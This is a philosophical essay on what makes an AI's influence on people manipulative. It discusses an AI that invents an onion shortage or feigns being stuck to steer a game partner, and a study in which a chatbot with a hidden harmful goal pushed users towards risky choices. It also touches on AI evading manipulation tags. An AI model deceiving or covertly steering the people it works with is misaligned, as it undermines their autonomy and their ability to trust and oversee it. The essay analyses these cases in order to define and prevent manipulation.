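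The result of the test depends on which part of the influence has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, asks whether it is the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism or the way someone produced the influence. The player hears the AI's claim that onions are short and can probably guess that it is meant to get her to fetch tomatoes, but she doesn't know that the shortage isn't real. She can also see the AI in front of the onions, but not that it is there on purpose. She may not realise that the AI timed its tomato soup so that she would see it, so a strict version of the test would count the demonstration as hidden too. Yet she would have little to complain about if she found out.

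Klenk thinks openness is not a reliable test of whether an influence is manipulative. Many ordinary decisions come from mental processes we aren't aware of, and triggering one of them isn't always manipulative. Some manipulation is also done openly. An estate agent may fill a house with the smell of fresh cookies to attract buyers who know what the agent is doing. A company may make a subscription so tiresome to cancel that customers give up, even though they know why it is so hard. Klenk also objects on moral grounds to defining manipulation as hidden. That definition implies that exposing manipulation ends it, which encourages people to make victims responsible for spotting it instead of regulating those who do it.

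Some defenders reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden, or at least deniable. That fits the blocked onions, since the AI can claim that it got stuck, but it doesn't fit a teenager who nags for a new phone. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) instead counts an influence as manipulative if the influencer either intended some aspect of it to stay hidden or disregarded that it was hidden. This could cover a company whose software selects a misleading page design because it sells more, even if nobody planned to mislead anyone.

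Another reply is that respect could still require openness along with other things, since open manipulation shows only that openness isn't enough. Klenk's worry about victims is also much weaker if the influencer has the duty to be open, because users don't have to uncover an aim that the AI must state.

Some hidden influences are harmless, such as the well-timed soup. One way to account for them is to ask whether an influence would still work if the influencer explained it. If the AI said, "I served that when you were looking so that you'd see the score," the player would learn just as much. If it said, "There are plenty of onions, but I'd like you to think there aren't," she would ignore the shortage. But if the AI admitted that it was blocking the onions on purpose, they would be just as hard to reach. Explaining an influence stops it from working only when it depends on a false belief.

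### Experiments on telling people about an influence

A nudge can still work when people are told about it, which suggests that nudges don't work only because people fail to notice them. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to fill in a hypothetical advance directive, a document that sets out which treatments someone would want if they became too ill to say. The form had a default choice already selected. The researchers told some people about the default beforehand and others afterwards, and gave them a chance to revise their decisions. The default still affected what people chose.

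In *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018), Bruns and colleagues found a similar result with money. A default amount raised laboratory participants' contributions to reducing carbon emissions. Telling participants that the default might influence them, what its purpose was, or both didn't significantly change its effect.

The results may mean that defaults are less objectionable than critics think, since they don't depend on ignorance, but they may also mean that knowing about an influence doesn't give people control over it. Someone who keeps the default after reading about it may have thought it over and not minded, or may have only skimmed the notice. Pajmon and Strle, in *The Transparency of Nudging*, count nudges that people learn about only afterwards among the most problematic for autonomy. Giving people a chance to revise their choice, as Loewenstein and colleagues did,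 at least lets them act on what they have learned.

Disclosure can also change how the adviser behaves. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar that they could see only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who had a closer look sent them suggestions. Some advisers earned more when the estimates were accurate, and others when the estimates were high. Advisers who earned more from high estimates suggested about $20 on average when this incentive was undisclosed, and about $24 when it was disclosed. Estimators who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, so their estimates were higher and less accurate than those of estimators who didn't know.

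Cain and colleagues suggest that some advisers who disclosed a conflict of interest exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice, and that others felt freer to exaggerate once they had disclosed it. Even without feelings, a chatbot may learn to offset the discount by pushing harder if its developers reward it for sales and customers can see a disclosure.

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more specific kind of disclosure. In the study, 488 people in the United States asked a chatbot for advice on a topic such as managing money. The chatbot had a hidden harmful goal, such as steering the user towards high-risk decisions. About half the participants used an ordinary chat window. The rest saw a notice after the third reply, warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply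 labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on a reply highlighted the manipulative phrase, explained how it might be affecting the reader and named the hidden goal it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how true they thought a statement was. The chatbot was trying to raise that rating. The rating rose by 15.3 points on average in the ordinary chat window and by 3.3 points with the tags. People who saw the tags also rated the advice as more biased (5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3).

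These disclosures may have worked better than the others because they showed people what to discount. A reader told that a form has a default still has to work out what difference the default makes, whereas a highlighted phrase shows her which words to distrust. But a notice that a chatbot could be manipulative is also a stronger warning than a notice about a default, and Smith and colleagues tested the notice, the tags and the explanations only together. They also didn't include an honest chatbot, so the study can't show whether the tags helped people judge each reply on its merits or made them distrust everything the chatbot said, including anything true. Both groups talked to the same chatbot, so the experiment also doesn't show what a chatbot would do if its developers had trained it to get round the tags.

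### Working through someone's reasoning

Another test is whether an influence works through a person's capacity to weigh reasons or bypasses it. In its simplest form, this test is far too lenient, because both methods rely on the player thinking clearly. The player who hears about the shortage reasons well, since fetching tomatoes would be sensible if the onions were running out. The blocked player also reasons well when she decides that onion soup isn't worth the detour.

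Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, considers stricter versions of the test and offers a counterexample to each. A politician who doubts that God exists may quote Scripture to religious voters, counting on them to infer that he is like them. This manipulates the voters without bypassing their reasoning altogether. A doctor who wants a patient to refuse a treatment may quote the death rate instead of the survival rate. This manipulates the patient by exploiting an existing weakness in her reasoning, without disrupting it the way frightening the public does.

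Gorin argues that someone can manipulate you even while leading you to do what you really have reason to do. In his case "Trust Me", someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. He spends the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn your trust, but has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. You acted well and for good reasons throughout, but if you later read his journal, you could reasonably conclude that he had been manipulating you all along. Gorin's explanation is that manipulators care whether a reason is effective, and good reasons are sometimes the most effective ones.

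An AI could do the same by giving the player ten games of excellent tips so that she will believe what it says about the onions in the eleventh. Each tip seems respectful on its own, because a player who fetches tomatoes after hearing the true score has everything she needs to make that decision. The disrespect may lie only in the plan, so we can't tell whether the AI respects her by looking at the tips alone. The adviser who picks a lenient test to get a new method adopted raises the same problem, because he too relies on the listener's reasoning.

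Klenk objects that the test is too strict as well. We often accept what people tell us without deliberating, because we think they are reliable, and they haven't manipulated us. But peer pressure and charm can be manipulative without bypassing anyone's reasoning.

A defender can answer the first objection by requiring only that the person's response depend on reasons, not that she deliberate consciously. A player who trusts the AI's tips without thinking about them would stop if they kept turning out wrong, so her trust depends on how good they are. Peer pressure is harder, because someone who drinks to keep his friends does have a reason to drink. On Massimo Renzo's account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, manipulators use our ability to respond to reasons to make us respond badly, which handles some of these cases. The exaggerated shortage fits this description well,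 but openly blocking the onions doesn't, since avoiding a detour is a good response to an obstacle.

### Not leading people into mistakes

Robert Noggle's theory also explains what is wrong with the exaggeration. In 1996 he described manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells too much on something less relevant. The theory judges influencers by what they consider ideal for the other person, which is a clear advantage for a test of respect. An AI that warns the player she is short of onions manipulates her if it knows there are plenty, but not if it has miscounted and warns her in good faith.

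The AI that pretends to be stuck also fails, because it wants the player to believe something false about why it is there. If it instead stands in front of the onions without pretending, looking straight at her, she believes nothing false, and on Noggle's account the AI hasn't manipulated her. Noggle may be right to use the word this way. The philosopher Claudia Mills also reserves "manipulation" for some ways of changing a person's mind, as opposed to her outward situation. But an influence can be disrespectful without being manipulative. Here the AI knows a good reason to fetch tomatoes, but it makes the onions harder to reach instead of sharing that reason.

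Pressure seems to be a problem for Noggle too. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes a husband who tells his wife, "Eat the food I cooked for you or I will hurt myself." He isn't trying to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle responds, in a more recent theory published in 2025, that pressure works by getting people to act against their better judgement, which is also a mistake. This fits someone who gives in to nagging just to make it stop, but it fits the wife less well, because she may sensibly judge that eating a bad lunch is better than risking an injury.

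The hardest cases for the theory are those where the influencer thinks it is preventing a mistake. For example, an AI might hide the cooking time so that the player won't overreact to it. This passes Noggle's test, because by the AI's own standards the omission brings her attention closer to the ideal, but the AI has still made part of her decision for her.

### Caring whether people see good reasons

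Klenk looks instead at why the influencer chose its method. On this account, influence is manipulative when it aims to have an effect and the influencer didn't choose the method in order to reveal reasons to the other person. Indifference to whether the other person sees good reasons is enough, even if the manipulator doesn't want them to make a mistake.

Klenk's account explains why Gorin's adviser was manipulative while giving excellent advice. It also fits automated systems better than theories that require a plan to trick someone. It implies that the company whose software selects a misleading page has manipulated its customers, even though it only wanted a page that sold well.

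Klenk's test can give different results for the same sentence, depending on why the AI says it. Suppose developers reward an AI each time the player fetches tomatoes, and it tries out thousands of remarks. It may settle on "Tomato soup scores double" because that works best. A considerate adviser would say the same thing, but this AI would have said "We're nearly out of onions" if that had worked slightly better. Developers could check why the AI mentions the score by putting it in a kitchen where all soups score the same. An AI that mentions the score to inform the player will stop saying that tomato soup scores double, while one that mentions it only to get her to fetch tomatoes may carry on.

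If an indifferent AI happens to tell the player the truth, she may have lost nothing in that one decision. A human adviser's indifference might itself offend her, but it is much less clear whether an AI has attitudes that could offend anyone. What the AI would do in other cases still matters, because she will hear its next remark too. For an AI, Klenk's test may therefore be most useful when applied to its behavior across many cases, including those where something other than the truth would be more effective.

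The test may also be too strict. People dress up for job interviews to make a good impression, not to reveal reasons for hiring them, and Klenk agrees that this doesn't look like manipulation. Similarly, an AI that puts a plate within the player's reach may want only to save her a few steps. The plate arguably shows her a reason, the shorter walk, but an obstacle in front of the onions shows her a longer walk in the same way. The difference seems to be that the plate makes her task easier for a reason the AI could give her, while the obstacle makes the onions harder to reach only to steer her.

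### Room to resist and to ask

Some defenders of nudges think that an influence respects people if they can easily resist it. The player could easily fetch onions after hearing about the shortage, but she doesn't resist because she doesn't know that she is being influenced.

An influence can also be hard to resist and still be respectful. If the AI says, "The pan behind you is on fire," and she can see the flames, she will hardly be able to carry on chopping, because the reason to stop is so good. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a more troubling case in their 1986 book on informed consent. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient doesn't take a drug, and the patient isn't convinced that she needs it but finds it awkward to refuse. His displeasure makes refusing harder but has no bearing on whether the drug will help. Whether an influence is respectful depends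 on whether the person can resist it when she doesn't find the reasons good enough.

Being able to question an influencer helps her find that out. An AI is answerable if she can ask what it is doing and why, it answers truthfully, and her objections can change what it does. Speech makes this easier, but an AI that influences her through actions can be answerable too. If she asks the AI in front of the onions why it is standing there, it could say, "To get you to fetch tomatoes, because they score double." It has still got in her way, but she now knows why and can tell it to move.

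Answerability isn't always necessary, since a truthful notice on the wall gives her a good reason even though she can't question it. It matters more when the influencer may have hidden aims, but people seldom ask about those. In Smith and colleagues' study, participants who saw the tags challenged the chatbot's motives in only 4.6% of their messages, while they argued with what it said in 28.4%. In 40.5%, they didn't push back at all. If users rarely ask about an AI's aims, answering honestly when they do won't be enough, and the AI will sometimes have to disclose its aims without being asked.

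### Leaving people better able to judge

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) focuses on the person's judgement rather than the influencer's method, and argues that a change of mind can be your own even when somebody else prompted it. Suppose you glance at your watch at noon and correctly conclude that it is noon. A philosopher then asks whether you would know the time if the watch had stopped at twelve the night before. You may well change your view of what knowledge is, and the new view is yours no matter who asked the question.

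Koralus thinks this is because human reason aims at "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if you would keep it whichever relevant questions you went on to consider. You don't have to consider them all, which would be paralysing, but you should respond to those that come up. An AI supports your autonomy if it helps you reach such judgements.

Phrasing an influence as a question isn't enough to make it respect reasoning. Koralus imagines someone in a hurry who would normally order fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant. The delivery app asks, "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" He worries about missing out and orders the most popular option instead. On reflection, he wouldn't consider popularity a good reason, so the question has led him away from a judgement he could have kept.

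The influence doesn't have to come in words, either. Koralus points out that seeing something that doesn't fit our preconceptions can raise an issue, just as a question can. When the player sees the score jump after a tomato soup, she may wonder whether the longer walk is worth it, as she would if the AI had told her about the score. If she concludes that it is, her judgement can survive further questions about how far away the tomatoes are and how long the soup takes, whereas a judgement based on the shortage won't survive her counting the onions.

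This is a demanding standard, and some people won't want what it offers. A patient who asks how many tablets to take needs only the number. Koralus allows for this by limiting which questions someone has to be able to face. Someone enjoying dinner with friends, for example, doesn't have to consider whether there are better friends at another table. An adviser can also give a quick answer that would hold up if the person looked into it.

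A bigger difficulty is that people can end up judging better after someone has treated them badly, like the student whose teacher manipulated them into taking a useful class. So better judgement alone can't make an influence respectful. Koralus's own account partly avoids this problem, because it requires the AI to aim at helping the person reach judgements she can stand by. This requirement is close to Klenk's idea that the influencer should care whether people see good reasons.

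### Whether one feature is enough

None of these features works as a complete definition, and there may not be one. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, suggest that cases of manipulation may resemble clear examples without all sharing one feature. They compare manipulation to mountains, which geologists can study without a precise rule for when a hill becomes one. The philosopher Anne Barnhill similarly thinks that in practice it is often more useful to identify the particular feature that worries people and ask whether it is a problem.

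Caring about reasons seems to be the most basic of these features for an AI that helps someone make a decision, provided that "caring" describes how the AI reliably behaves and not how it feels. An AI that reliably chooses its methods to show people what bears on their choice will rarely have to hide anything, and it will usually leave them better able to judge. Answering truthfully also lets other people check whether it has this habit. Ease of resistance has a separate benefit, because it limits the damage when an AI is wrong about what the reasons are.

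### What current rules require

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative and deceptive techniques, without singling out speech or action. The ban applies when a technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the objective or just the effect. The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that influence physical environments, so the ban can cover a robot's movements as well as a chatbot's sentences. The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, mention sounds, images and video that people can't perceive.

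The European Commission's guidelines on the ban, published in February 2025, distinguish lawful persuasion from manipulation, which they associate with covert techniques that undermine autonomy. Under the guidelines, persuasion can appeal to emotions as well as reason, but it should be transparent, give accurate information and support people's ability to weigh it up. The guidelines thus combine openness with several of the other features. None of the four methods in the kitchen would break the law, though, because steering the player towards the more valuable soup does them no significant harm.

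Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, sets a stricter standard. The January 2026 version allows Claude to influence people only by legitimate means, including demonstrations, evidence and sound arguments. It forbids creating false impressions through actions, technically true statements or selective emphasis. Under these rules, Claude may tell the player the score or show it to her, but pretending to be stuck is as much a deception as inventing a shortage.

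The constitution also treats it as a warning sign if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable telling them about. This test is close to asking whether an influence would still work if the influencer explained it. It has the same gap, because an AI could be comfortable announcing that it was blocking the onions. Other parts of the constitution help fill that gap, such as the instruction to respect people's right to reach conclusions through their own reasoning.

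OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document for that company's models, says in versions from 2025 that the assistant must not steer users to pursue its own agenda. It gives psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as examples. A model does these things mostly through what it writes or omits, as one would expect in rules developed largely for a chatbot. But on this account they are wrong because of the hidden agenda, and an agent that quietly rearranged a user's files to push her towards a decision would be pursuing one just as much.

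So these rules mostly distinguish influences by their features rather than their channel. They are evidence of what lawmakers and companies want, but not of whether AI systems comply. Some of these features are also hard to observe from outside.

### A presumption in favour of words

That difficulty gives the best remaining argument for the channel. Even if words have no special value in themselves, they make several of these features easier to provide. The AI can give the reason for fetching tomatoes in four words, add that the walk is longer, and answer the player's questions. A demonstration can show her the score but can't easily show that the rules will change in the next round. Some reasons are almost impossible to act out, such as why the table-carrying robot needed to face the door.

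Words are also easier to check than actions. Someone with the records of a thousand games could search for every remark about a shortage and compare it with the number of onions left. The same records would show how often the AI stood in front of the onions, but not whether it was blocking the player, waiting for a pot or stuck. To find out, an auditor might have to rerun the system with different partners or different rewards. Developers who want rules that other people can enforce would do well to start by requiring the AI to give its reasons in words when it can.

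Speech is therefore the default, though there is often a good enough reason to depart from it. The player may have asked for quiet, the kitchen may be too noisy, or she may not trust what the AI says and would rather see the score for herself. The default also applies only to speech that gives reasons, which the table-carrying robot's claim to know best does not.

Fluent speech can make missing reasons harder to notice. A player who keeps finding the AI in front of the onions will soon suspect that it is trying to influence them. But if the AI says "We're nearly out of onions", it sounds like a helpful teammate whether or not the statement is true. Klenk points out that we can't identify manipulation from the words alone. For example, "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation.

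Smith and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to detect manipulative tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labelled the same 100 replies, and their agreement was between 0.35 and 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A language model given the same task agreed with them at only 0.01 to 0.11. The tags that protected participants so well came from the chatbot's plan, which an ordinary user doesn't have. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to choose a tactic and a hidden goal before writing each reply.

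The presumption is therefore strongest where someone can compare what an AI says with the facts or with its reasons for saying it. It is weaker in a private conversation on a subject the user knows little about, which is when people are most likely to want advice. When participants talked to Smith and colleagues' chatbot without the tags and it steered them towards something harmful, they gave it an average of 5 out of 7 for good intentions.
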